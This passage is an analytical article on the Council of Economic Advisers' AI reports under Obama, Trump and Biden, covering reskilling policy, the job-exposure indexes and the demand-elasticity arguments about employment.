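# How the White House Council of Economic Advisers Has Analysed AI, from Obama to Trump's Second Term

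## The council and what it stressed under each president

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) is a small body of economists in the Executive Office of the President. Congress created it in the Employment Act of 1946. The president appoints its members, and a staff of economists, some on loan from universities and other agencies, does much of the drafting. The council advises the president privately, publishes its own studies and writes chapters of the *Economic Report of the President*, which goes to Congress every year. Since 2016 it has produced analyses of artificial intelligence (AI), some alone and some with partners, under Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Trump again.

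### An analyst inside the White House

The 1946 act requires the Economic Report to give Congress "timely and authoritative information" about the economy and to set out the administration's own programme, according to the White House's *A Summary of the 2019 Economic Report of the President* (2019). These two tasks can conflict, because the same economists describe the economy and defend the policies of the president who appointed them.

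The council's members leave with the president who appointed them. In a roster of past members, the Council of Economic Advisers (2019) recorded that Obama's chair, Jason Furman, and the other two members left on 20 January 2017, the day Trump took office. The first Trump appointee took the oath on 31 August, and the new chair, Kevin Hassett, on 13 September.

The economist Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Reentry from Out of the Labor Market* (2019), called the council's yearly report "a loyalist's view of the current economic situation". Taylor expected some people to search it for evidence and others to attack it, and thought it useful for both purposes. *Macroeconomic Overview*, a chapter from Congress's Joint Economic Committee, was much harsher about the 2019 edition, accusing it of cherry-picking data and leaving out entire subjects. That chapter attacks Trump's whole economic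 record, so it is partisan too. In the AI documents, most of the figures on the technology and its effects come from outside researchers, and readers can check them. The president's priorities show more in the choice of subject and in the pages on policy.

### The documents and their occasions

The series begins on 20 December 2016, a month before Obama left office, with the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). Staff from five White House offices wrote it: the CEA, the Domestic Policy Council, the National Economic Council, the budget office and the science office. A White House report in October had recommended a study of AI's economic effects by the end of the year, according to a White House summary with the same title as the December report. Furman and four other officials signed the December report and left the problem to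 "the next Administration and its successors".

In Trump's first term, the council first addressed AI indirectly. Its July 2018 report on adult training, *Addressing America's Reskilling Challenge*, treats automation as one of several reasons for workers to learn new skills. A full treatment of AI followed in March 2019 as chapter 7 of that year's Economic Report, *Adapting to Technological Change with Artificial Intelligence while Mitigating Cyber Threats*. The council presented the chapter as an update to the 2016 study, which it described as a "sweeping report" by Obama's council, although four other offices had shared the work. It argued that the technology had changed enough since then to need a fresh look.

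Under Biden, the council and the European Commission published *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Future of Workforces in the European Union and the United States of America* in December 2022. The study grew out of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum that the United States and the European Union had set up in 2021. It appeared within days of ChatGPT's release, too early to take account of it. The council's first long discussion of AI after that release was Chapter 7 of the March 2024 Economic Report, *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*. A companion paper, *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in July 2024. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the administration's main directive on AI, Biden had told the council's chair to report on AI's effects on the labour market.

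Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. A year later, the Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The title borrows historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the paper raises the possibility that AI will cause a second such split. In April 2026 the council reworked the paper as chapter 5 of the Economic Report, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the opening is almost word for word the same, but the chapter changes "global dominance" through technology exports to "global supremacy". The council now lists a senior economist, Andre Barbe, who covers both international trade and AI.

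### Obama's three strategies

The 2016 report recommends investing in AI, educating and training people for the jobs it will create, and helping workers through the change while giving them more power to claim a share of the gains. Furman had said that the biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it, and as part of the first strategy, the report calls for more federal research money, a larger and more diverse AI workforce, and competition policy that would stop a company with most of a market's customer data from shutting out newcomers.

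The Executive Office of the President estimated the cost of expanding job training. Programs under the main federal training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, then received about $3 billion a year and trained about 175,000 people. A sixfold increase, to $18 billion, would match Germany's spending as a share of national output. At $6,000 per person, the extra $15 billion would retrain 2.5 million more people a year.

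The third strategy takes up the most pages. Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans were receiving unemployment insurance, so the report calls for 26 weeks of benefits in every state and up to 52 more where job losses are heavy. It also proposes wage insurance, under which the government would replace up to half of the lost pay for workers who accept a lower-paid job. People who lose a job after more than 20 years in it earn nearly a quarter less in the next one. Other proposals include a higher minimum wage, wider overtime pay, stronger unions, and heavier taxes on capital, on the reasoning that AI could shift income from workers to owners.

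Obama had already proposed much of this to Congress for other reasons, including the wage insurance, two free years of community college and a 28 percent top rate on capital gains. The report acknowledges that most of its strategies would matter with or without AI. It argues that other rich countries had gone through the same technological changes over four decades, yet inequality had risen further in the United States, and the share of men aged 25 to 54 in the labour force had fallen more steeply than almost anywhere else. Policies and institutions therefore probably explained the difference. The United States, for instance, was spending 0.1 percent of national output on training and job-search help, against an average of 0.6 percent in other rich countries. The argument is fair for computers and robots, but it applies to AI only if AI spreads as those technologies did, and the report itself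 allows for a larger shock that would need "a more aggressive policy response".

The council rejected the popular idea of replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, an unconditional cash payment to everyone. Furman argued that this would mean giving up on keeping people in work, when the actual problem was matching them to new jobs.

### Reskilling, and the dispute over whether it works

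Trump's first council kept the second of Obama's strategies and devoted a report to it, *Addressing America's Reskilling Challenge*, which is mostly about who pays for adult learning. The Council of Economic Advisers observed that Americans make most of their investment in skills during the first 25 years of life. After that, public funding drops away and employers become the largest investors. Taylor's *Reskilling over a Lifetime* (Conversable Economist, 2018) cites the report's estimate that employers spend about $40,000 per person on formal training between the ages of 25 and 64, or roughly $1,000 a year. Informal learning on the job may be worth more than twice as much.

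Federal money could fill part of the gap, but the council thought Congress had restricted its use with rules designed for an earlier labour market. Employers presumably know which skills they want, but workers and colleges find out late, and the data for comparing the requirements of different jobs are poor. The council therefore made coordination among employers, workers and colleges central to its answer. Taylor added that a company that trains workers may only benefit the rival that hires them next.

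Automation was one reason for the urgency. *Reskilling America's Workers*, from a commercial training site, gives the report's figures as a loss of about 14 percent of jobs and substantial changes to another 32 percent. Both numbers match a study that Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini had written a few months earlier for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the council very probably took them from there. In that study, 14 percent is the share of jobs across 32 countries with an estimated probability of automation above 70 percent, as IZA World of Labor (2018) reported. The other 32 percent are jobs with a probability between 50 and 70 percent, which the OECD describes as likely to change significantly. Both figures are estimates of risk across those countries, not forecasts of US job losses. The same study put the high-risk share of US jobs at 10 percent, according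 to Axios' *A respite from the robots (but a retraining emergency)* (2018).

The report had a clear political use. Within days of its release, Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing the President's National Council for the American Worker* (2018), that set up a body to write a national training strategy. An op-ed in *The Dallas Morning News*, which the White House reposted as *We Must Build Workers' Skills More Effectively* (2018), explicitly linked the campaign to AI. Taylor was glad to see the subject raised but doubted that economists had much influence in that White House.

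The foreign retraining programs that the council cited had modest results. Germany gives unemployed people vouchers for training courses, and a course usually qualifies only if 70 percent of its unemployed trainees find work within six months of finishing. According to the report, as quoted by Conversable Economist, people who used the vouchers were less likely to have a job for up to two years, because they were studying instead of looking for work. After four years they were two percentage points more likely to have one. A second German voucher, which pays private agencies for placing people in jobs, reached 2 percent of job seekers.

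Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the centre-right American Action Forum, pointed out in the forum's *Workforce Development* (2018) that Washington had been retraining people for years under earlier laws and that few people considered those efforts a success. One of them, Trade Adjustment Assistance, was meant to retrain workers who had lost jobs to trade agreements, and he called the agreements' unpopularity "in part testament" to its failure. He also used the OECD study to argue against the council. Automation risk in that study is highest in the jobs teenagers hold, which suggests that first-time schooling matters more than retraining, and American schools were leaving a third of fourth-graders below the basic level in reading. The point about age is a good one, but the evidence on past programmes is thin, since voters can dislike trade deals for many reasons unrelated to the quality of retraining.

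In June 2019, less than a year after making the case for reskilling, the council reviewed 47 federal employment and training programmes that cost nearly $19 billion a year. It found them largely ineffective apart from apprenticeships, and noted that few had been rigorously evaluated, according to CC Daily's *Ineffective job training programs* (2019). The council's two reports are compatible, because workers may need new skills even if the government is bad at supplying them. But the second was more useful to people who wanted to spend less. Within weeks, *Federal Job Training* (2019), published by Downsizing Government, a site that argues for cutting federal programmes, cited it as support for the view that such training had achieved little since the 1930s.

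The Georgetown economist Harry Holzer (2019), in *The CEA Training Report*, replied that the council had misread its own sources. Several studies it cited, some of them Holzer's own, show gains in earnings. Its chart of rising federal spending was not adjusted for inflation, and real funding had fallen by almost two-thirds over four decades. The council also left out the programmes with the best results, which work with local employers to train people for a particular industry. In a randomised trial of one of these, Year Up, young adults' earnings rose by 53 percent at first and were still 40 percent higher two years on. Holzer had once sat on the board of the pro-training group that published the reply. Most of the programmes it praises are local, so nobody could yet say how they would fare at national scale.

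Both sides relied on one large federal evaluation, whose results were more specific than either side's claims. Mathematica's *New Study Finds Positive Impacts of Staff Assistance* (2019) reports that job seekers who got individual help from staff earned 20 percent more on average, while the effect of training was inconclusive. Holzer explains that few people in the group offered training took it and many in the comparison group found training elsewhere, so the two groups differed too little to test its effect. The 2016 report had likewise found good evidence for low-cost services such as job-search advice. Given this evidence, the council could justifiably call federal training unproven, but not "largely ineffective".

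None of these studies singled out workers whose jobs AI can do. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) assembled records of more than 1.6 million spells of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023. In a later version with newer data, Hyman and colleagues found that training raised the earnings of people from highly AI-exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–2024. That is a much better return than Holtz-Eakin would have predicted. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work, and a smaller part came from courses that taught people to work with AI.

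### From worker protection to dominance

In its 2019 chapter, the Council of Economic Advisers kept reskilling and apprenticeships but added newer priorities: research funding, a presidential order on American leadership in AI, the removal of regulatory barriers (with lighter guidance for self-driving cars as the main example) and trade rules that stop foreign governments from demanding companies' source code. It devoted a good part of the chapter to cybersecurity. Like Furman, the council rejected a universal basic income, but it worried more than he did that the payment would discourage work and take away the meaning people find in it. Its programme did not include unions or minimum wages, which had featured in 2016.

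Biden's economists returned to the effects of AI on workers and considered regulation alongside them. The 2022 study with the European Commission recommended training, help with job transitions, and stronger regulators to ensure that AI systems are fair and transparent to workers. Executive Order 14110 directed the Labor Department to write principles for employers on avoiding harm to their staff, and it encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to protect competition among AI companies. The 2024 chapter discussed competition, property rights and regulation as well as labour-market policy. Most of these concerns were already in the 2016 report, including bargaining power, competition and bias in hiring software. The larger change was that by 2023 the president was issuing binding instructions about AI, whereas Obama's team had left advice for a successor.

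In 2026 the council reversed the order of importance. The policy pages of the April chapter, headed "The Trump Revolution", are about building. In them the council praises a tax law that lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment, faster permits for data centres and power plants, foreign investment pledges, and a December 2025 order against state-level barriers. It also discusses electricity at length, because data centres could use 7 to 12 percent of the country's supply by 2028, up from 4 percent in 2023. The headline of Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) suggests that the trade press read the January paper as an argument in the president's favour.

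The council's double role is also clearest in this chapter. On regulation, the White House cites studies of the costs to growth, innovation, small firms and the poor, but none of the benefits. To predict the benefits of Trump's policies, it relies on the council's own earlier estimates that the tax law would raise investment by 7 to 10 percent and that deregulation would add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades. The deregulation estimate covers rules across the whole economy, so it can't show what loosening AI rules alone would achieve.

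American leadership in AI is a theme throughout the series. Obama's team wanted to ensure the nation's "continued leadership in the creation and use of AI". Deregulation also appeared on a small scale in 2016, when the council recommended that states relax occupational licensing and zoning rules so that workers could move to where the jobs were. But the council no longer proposes policies to help workers. The April chapter reviews the evidence on AI and employment, but its policy section includes no retraining, wage insurance or other help for people who lose their jobs. The chapter cites the administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 at length on data centres and permits, but the council left out the plan's section on workers, which calls for rapid retraining of people displaced by AI.

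## Estimates of which jobs AI threatens

A government needs some idea of which workers AI will displace, whether it plans to retrain them or leave them to the market. Obama's and Biden's economists both approached this by comparing a judgement of what AI could do, now or soon, with descriptions of the work in each occupation. The descriptions came largely from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of the activities and skills that occupations involve. Obama's team took its headline figures from outside studies of automation risk. Biden's council built an index of AI exposure, which counts work that AI could assist as well as work it could take over, so a high score may be good or bad for the worker.

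### The range in the 2016 report

In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President reported that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two. The high figure came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. In 2013 they had asked AI experts to classify occupations by how feasible it would be to replace them with foreseeable technology, then counted the Americans working in the vulnerable ones. The low figure came from a 2016 study for the OECD by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who objected that machines take over tasks and that an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

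The choice of unit explains most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, so if the experts thought a machine could replace one, everyone in it counted as at risk. Arntz and her co-authors looked at the tasks within each job. Most jobs include something a machine can't do, so few would disappear completely. Much of the gap therefore consists of jobs that automation might change but not eliminate. Two days after the report came out, the Oxford Martin School (2016), where Frey and Osborne ran a research programme, announced that the White House had used their 47 percent estimate, but did not mention the 9 percent estimate.

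For scale, Obama's economists pointed out that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses add slightly more. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a cashier whose shop closes can look for work in another shop, but not if shops stop employing cashiers. The economists acknowledged that whether the economy could handle losses on this scale would depend on how fast they came and how many of them were in occupations that are hard to leave.

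The council sorted Frey and Osborne's results by pay. It found that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. However, the council labelled these numbers inconsistently in its chart, as the share of jobs with a high probability of automation in the title and as the median probability of automation on the axis. If the axis label is right, the figures mean that the typical low-paid job had an 83 percent chance of automation, not that 83 percent of low-paid jobs had a high chance.

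The pattern is clear on either reading, and the OECD study found it too. Arntz and her co-authors estimated that 44 percent of American workers without a high-school diploma held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. Obama's team expected people to keep their advantage over machines in creativity, judgement and social intelligence, an advantage held mostly by educated people.

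### Counting driving jobs

The 2016 report also contains one estimate that the council made from scratch: the number of jobs that self-driving vehicles might eliminate or substantially change. The council picked occupations that consist mainly of driving and gave each a weight for the share of its jobs at risk. School-bus drivers have a low weight because they also look after children. Long-distance trucking involves little besides driving, so its weight ranges from 0.8 to 1.0. Applied to the 1,678,280 heavy-truck drivers employed in May 2015, those weights give 1.34 million to 1.68 million threatened jobs, more than half of the council's total for all the occupations.

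| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Weight | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 0.80–1.00 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light-truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 0.20–0.60 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.30–0.40 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed ride-sharing drivers | 364,000 | 0.90–1.00 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.60–1.00 | 108,580–180,960 |
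| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.60–1.00 | 101,170–168,620 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2,196,940–3,089,990 |

The total depends mostly on the weights, and the council described their sources only in general terms, as job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology. It also stressed that the total leaves out any new jobs and that the change could take "years or decades".

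At least one of these occupations has so far grown. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found that online shopping had increased the number of light-truck delivery drivers, while helping to cut retail sales jobs by a quarter in a decade. This doesn't refute the council's estimate, which counted the jobs that a technology could threaten once it arrived. But the estimate had no date, so it is very hard to test, and nobody could have used it in 2016 to predict that delivery driving was about to expand.

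### How the 2024 index works

Biden's council introduced its index in *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the March 2024 Economic Report. It published the full method that July in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the design came from Rakesh Kochhar of the Pew Research Center, who had produced a similar measure in 2023.

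O*NET rates every occupation on the same 41 work activities. Kochhar had marked 16 of these as highly exposed to AI, and the council kept his list. It includes processing information, analysing data, thinking creatively, scheduling, working with computers and operating vehicles. The other 25 include moving objects, repairing equipment, teaching, selling, negotiating and giving advice.

For each activity, O*NET reports its importance to the occupation on a scale from 1 to 5. Some activities score high almost everywhere, so the council standardised the ratings: it subtracted the workforce average for that activity and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. Suppose that processing information averages 3.0 across the workforce, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An occupation that rates it 4.0 then gets a standardised score of +2. The last step is a subtraction:

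*Exposure = average standardised importance of the 16 exposed activities − average standardised importance of the other 25*

An occupation with averages of 0.6 and 0.1 would score 0.5, meaning that exposed activities are half a standard deviation more important to it than the rest. Among broad groups, architects and engineers score highest, at 0.44. Among single occupations, people who interview applicants for government benefits score highest, at 0.92, and human resources managers score lowest, at −0.67. Those managers do a lot of demanding work with information, but they score low because staffing, coaching and negotiating matter even more in their jobs.

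The Council of Economic Advisers called an occupation highly exposed if it ranked in the top quarter of all occupations, which required a score of about 0.25. These occupations employ 20 percent of workers. That figure depends heavily on the cut-off, because the scores rise smoothly, with no natural gap between exposed jobs and the others. The council acknowledged this and repeated the analysis with the top half and the top tenth. The share of exposed workers changed, but the pattern across incomes stayed roughly the same.

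To separate workers whom AI might replace from those it might help, the council added a measure of difficulty that it called performance requirements. O*NET rates the level at which a worker must perform each activity on a scale from 1 to 7. In checking compliance with rules, for example, reviewing forms for completeness rates a 1, evaluating a complicated insurance claim a 4, and ruling on a complicated court motion a 6. The council standardised these levels and averaged them over the 16 exposed activities. It reasoned that simple work is the cheapest to automate fully, while AI is more likely to assist workers with difficult work. The council called occupations with high exposure and below-median requirements "potentially AI-vulnerable". These occupations employ about 10 percent of workers.

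More than a third of workers in the third and fourth tenths of the earnings scale, counting from the bottom, have highly exposed jobs, and their performance requirements tend to be low. Exposure is also high in the top two tenths, at over a quarter, but there the requirements are usually high too. The White House gave these shares by education:

| Education | Highly exposed | Potentially vulnerable |
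|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 11% | 9% |
| High-school graduate | 17% | 14% |
| Some college | 22% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 21% | 6% |

College graduates are thus nearly the most exposed group but the least vulnerable. Women are only slightly more exposed than men, but 12 percent of them are vulnerable, compared with 9 percent of men. Vulnerable workers are most concentrated in office support and transport, and they are more common in rural areas. The share of workers who are vulnerable also rises with age, although the early signs of AI-related trouble have since appeared among young workers.

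The threatened workers are higher up the income scale in the 2024 index than in the 2016 analysis. Frey and Osborne's figures put the lowest-paid workers at greatest risk, but the 2024 index rates many of them as fairly safe because they do manual work in which the 16 activities matter little.

### What the July checks established

In one of several tests of its index, the Council of Economic Advisers compared its exposure scores with Kochhar's and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The close match is unsurprising because both used the same database and the same 16 activities. It shows that the council's changes to the arithmetic made little difference, but not whether the list of activities was right.

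The council also compared its scores with several other recent indexes. It found positive correlations with all of them and inferred that its basic conclusions about exposure probably did not depend on the choice of measure. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023), by Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro, compared scores from a decade of studies. According to the summary in *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), those scores were only weakly correlated, some of them negatively, and no single one predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination did better and explained about 30 percent of the differences between occupations. The choice of measure may therefore matter more than the council thought. None of the indexes in the council's comparison assessed performance requirements, so, as the council admitted, the comparison gave only limited support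 to the vulnerable category.

Employment data provided more relevant evidence. Vulnerable occupations had grown more slowly than exposed occupations with high requirements, and workers in 2022–2023 were slightly less likely to move into them than before the pandemic. But the slower growth goes back nearly two decades, long before ChatGPT. Deming and colleagues find that secretarial, billing and similar office work has been declining since 1990, and its share of all jobs has fallen by more than half. The index clearly identifies occupations that were already struggling, but it doesn't show whether AI will make their situation worse. When the council looked at industries in 2023, exposure explained very little of the change in their growth.

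The council acknowledged that it "cannot distinguish to what degree these patterns reflect the impacts of AI" beyond those of older technology. Its index overlaps with established measures of how computers had changed work. Exposed jobs tend to be more routine, and jobs with high performance requirements involve much more abstract thinking. Exposed activities had become more difficult since 2007, but so had all the others, which suggests a general rise in skill rather than a response to AI. The problem is an old one in economics, and the council cited a well-known study that could not separate the apparent effects of computers on workers from those of pencils.

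### From exposure to job loss

Readers easily mistake an exposure index for a forecast of job losses. Axios ran the headline *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden*, though the article included the council's warning that not all of these workers would lose their jobs.

Some economists object that a job's average exposure to AI hides how its tasks fit together. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) cites two papers that make this case, by Mert Demirer and colleagues and by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Demirer's group treats a job as a chain of steps, with AI taking over whole stretches at a time. If the exposed steps are adjacent, an employer can automate them together and rearrange the rest, but if they are scattered, a person must keep stepping in, even though the average exposure is the same. Gans and Goldfarb consider tasks that depend on one another for quality, where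 one step that AI does badly can hold back the whole job.

Others point to the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the obstacles that slow adoption, and Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured large gaps between theoretical exposure and actual use in several occupations. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* cites reports in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found no noticeable fall in employment in occupations that earlier scores had rated highly exposed.

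The council had anticipated much of this. The White House wrote that vulnerable workers would not "inevitably lose their jobs", because AI can usually automate only part of a job. Children would still need an adult on board a self-driving school bus, and airliners still have pilots a century after the first autopilots. The council also declined to predict total employment or the timing of any effects. These points are a sound defence of the exposure score, but a weaker defence of the vulnerable category, which is a claim about who is likely to be harmed. That claim depends on judgements about which activities AI can do and whether the difficulty of those activities protects the people who do them.

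### The choice of sixteen activities

*Follow the money* (2024) proposes an index based on what AI start-ups sell, and says researchers sometimes choose the AI applications behind their scores arbitrarily. The council's list of exposed activities is based on Kochhar's judgement, and parts of it look odd today. It includes thinking creatively, but not interpreting information for other people or using up-to-date knowledge.

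Records of what people do with AI offer a way to check the council's estimates. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used another AI model to match 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024 to O*NET activities. They name four broad activities that were more common in the conversations than in the workforce: getting information, using up-to-date knowledge, communicating with outsiders and interpreting information for others. Of these, the council had counted only getting information as exposed.

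The two measures rank some occupations very differently. The council ranked writers and authors among its 25 least exposed occupations, along with bartenders and dishwashers. Tomlinson and colleagues place them near the top, with translators and mathematicians. The council's equal weighting probably explains part of the difference. Its index counts controlling machines and operating vehicles as much as thinking creatively, and writers do very little of the first two. Conversely, paralegals are among the council's most exposed occupations, while legal support workers score close to the bottom in the Microsoft data.

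Usage data have their own biases. Logs from a text chatbot don't capture the self-driving technology that threatens lorry drivers, and users of a free consumer product in 2024 did not represent the workforce well. Even so, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since adopted the Microsoft scores as part of its AI exposure categories, which suggests that federal statisticians want evidence of use alongside expert judgement.

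The Council of Economic Advisers did say that the list reflected AI's current and expected abilities, and it advised caution with exact rankings. The White House added that AI might automate different tasks from those that existing measures cover. That warning is fair, but the index has no way to account for such a change. Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) presents an index that does, by rescoring occupations at each of five stages of AI capability.

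When AI models do the scoring, updated estimates can vary with the model used. Lund and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the scoring rules from the most widely cited exposure study, led by a team at OpenAI in 2023. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The disagreement was greatest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, where policymakers would most want a reliable number.

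### Whether difficulty protects a job

The performance measure was the council's main addition to Kochhar's work, and it has held up less well than the rest. It rests on the assumption that work which is hard for people is also hard, or at least expensive, to automate. That was reasonable for earlier computers, which took over filing and typing and made analysts more productive. But today's models can do advanced coding and mathematics, which are very hard for people and don't require a body. By the council's reasoning, electrical engineers, who have some of the highest performance requirements of any exposed occupation, should be among the safest.

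Several findings count against the council's assumption that the hard parts of a job shield the worker. According to Lund and colleagues, Dominski and Lee found that job losses and shorter hours in highly exposed occupations were concentrated in complex reasoning and problem-solving. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries and separated automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it. Only the second kind predicted stagnant wages and job losses, presumably because it takes over the hard parts of the job. Tomlinson and colleagues found almost no relationship between an occupation's pay and how applicable AI was to it, with a correlation of 0.13. But they caution against reading their scores as job losses, since the number of bank tellers rose even though cash machines took over one of their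 central tasks.

The Council of Economic Advisers acknowledged this weakness. It wrote that AI might be used more in highly paid work, where automation saves more money. It also cited a study of call centres in which the least experienced workers gained most from AI, and it accepted that a job's low requirements today might not predict which workers would fail to adapt. These reservations are sound, and they mean that the 10 percent figure is an estimate of who is vulnerable if AI affects jobs as earlier computers did.

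Another approach is to measure workers' circumstances instead of the difficulty of their tasks. Sam Manning and colleagues, whose study Lund and colleagues also describe, combined exposure with workers' savings, transferable skills, age and ability to move. They found that most people in highly exposed occupations were well placed to cope, but that some groups had little to fall back on. These measures are probably a better guide to whom to help than performance requirements, because a worker with no savings and few transferable skills is in difficulty whichever tasks AI can do next.

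## Evidence on growth and employment

Employment depends on how much customers buy as well as on which tasks AI can do, so even a perfect list of those tasks would not show how many people will lose their jobs. If AI makes a service cheaper and customers buy much more of it, the people who provide it may have more work than before. Trump's economists relied on this argument in 2019 and 2026, and it largely explains why they were fairly calm about jobs.

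### When cheaper production creates jobs

In its 2019 chapter, the Council of Economic Advisers divided the effect of a new technology on an industry's workforce into two parts. One is the factor-substitution effect, in which better tools let a company produce the same output with fewer workers. The other is the scale effect, in which the company's costs and prices fall, so it sells more and needs workers to produce the extra output.

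The balance between the two depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose that labour is a company's only cost, that wages stay the same, and that the company passes the whole saving on to its customers. If each worker produces 20 percent more, the price falls by roughly 20 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 10 percent more. The existing staff could produce 20 percent more, so the company needs about 10 percent fewer people. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by about 30 percent and the company needs about 10 percent more people. The general rule is:

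*Change in employment ≈ (elasticity − 1) × productivity gain*

The rule is an approximation. Exact arithmetic gives a fall of 8.7 percent in the first case and a rise of 9.5 percent in the second.

Real companies also pay for rent, energy and materials, so a saving on labour lowers their total costs by a smaller percentage. If labour is half of the cost, the same 20 percent gain cuts the price by only about 10 percent, and employment grows only if the elasticity is above 2. A company with few competitors may keep some of the saving as profit, which raises the threshold further.

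The council used farming as its example of low elasticity. American farms became far more productive during the 20th century and food became cheaper, but people did not eat much more of it. Agriculture's share of employment fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. This did not cause mass unemployment, because families spent the money they saved on other things and other industries hired. Low elasticity in one industry therefore need not reduce total employment, but many people have to change their line of work.

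The council expected wages to go through three phases. Before AI is good enough to use, companies expand in anticipation and compete for workers, which raises pay somewhat. When AI arrives, workers compete with it and pay falls for a while. Eventually new businesses form around the technology, and wages end higher than they began. The council did not estimate how far pay would fall in the second phase, and said only that this phase would last "a span of years".

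### Ride-hailing as a stand-in for self-driving cars

The council's case study of elasticity was self-driving vehicles, but its evidence comes from ride-hailing apps, whose cars have human drivers. The apps took over the work of taxi dispatchers. Rides became cheaper and the number of drivers rose, with Uber alone adding 460,000 in three years. In data from JPMorgan Chase, the share of people who had earned money from a ride-hailing platform in the past year reached 2.4 percent in March 2018. The council concluded that demand for rides was elastic.

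The council inferred that the elasticity must be high because employment had grown. To measure it, the council would have had to compare the change in fares with the change in rides. Employment could have grown for other reasons, for instance because the apps made cars easier to find or because flexible hours attracted people who would never have driven a taxi. The JPMorgan figure also counts someone who drove for one weekend the same as a full-time driver. In slides from July 2019, *Adapting to Technological Change with Artificial Intelligence*, the council added that average wages in the industry had dropped.

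A bigger problem is that the apps replaced dispatchers but still needed drivers, whereas self-driving cars replace the drivers. Once rides need almost no driving labour, an increase in rides cannot bring the driving jobs back. Cheaper rides could create work in cleaning, repairing and remotely monitoring the cars, but this would help the drivers whom Obama's economists counted in 2016 only if they moved into that work. The council evidently saw the difference, since it wrote in the slides that with autonomous vehicles "employment might drop again". In the chapter it treated growth in the self-driving market as outside its scope, though it quoted a forecast by the consultancy PwC that the market for shared, on-demand vehicles would grow from $87 billion in 2017 to $1.4 trillion by 2030. Revenue is a poor guide to jobs, however, in an industry that is trying to remove its main labour cost.

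### Jevons' paradox

Seven years later the council made the same argument by drawing on the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 Jevons observed that more efficient engines had increased the use of coal, because they made it worth burning coal for more purposes. The Council of Economic Advisers applied this to labour and gave three conditions under which AI would increase employment. AI must make workers substantially more productive, the savings must reach customers as lower prices, and demand must then grow faster than the labour needed per unit falls, which is equivalent to the elasticity threshold.

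The council granted that these conditions might seem strong, but replied that the paradox had appeared in many fields, citing coal, irrigation water, electric light and road space. Each time, people used more of a physical resource when it became cheaper to use, which does not show that employers will do the same with workers.

Radiologists are the only example that concerns AI and jobs. People once predicted that AI would replace them, yet their employment is historically high. The council wrote only that something similar to Jevons' paradox "may be occurring", and this caution was justified. It did not report how much more productive AI had made radiologists, whether scans had become cheaper, or how much lower prices had increased demand, so the example doesn't test any of the three conditions. Insured patients often don't know what a scan costs, so lower prices may not increase demand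 much. Employment may instead be high because an ageing population needs more scans at any price, or because AI does too little of a radiologist's job to replace one. The example is therefore weak evidence for Jevons' paradox, though it is good evidence against confident predictions that a profession will disappear.

Neither Trump-era analysis estimates the elasticity of demand for the kinds of work that AI is changing, such as programming, customer service and translation. This elasticity is hard to estimate because AI changes the quality of the work as well as its price. Without such estimates, the argument shows only that employment could rise. The council also points out that most Americans now work in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. This historical argument is stronger because it does not depend on elasticity in any single industry. But history is little help in predicting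 how long people displaced by AI will wait for the new jobs, or whether they will be able to do them.

### From a robot study to a table of forecasts

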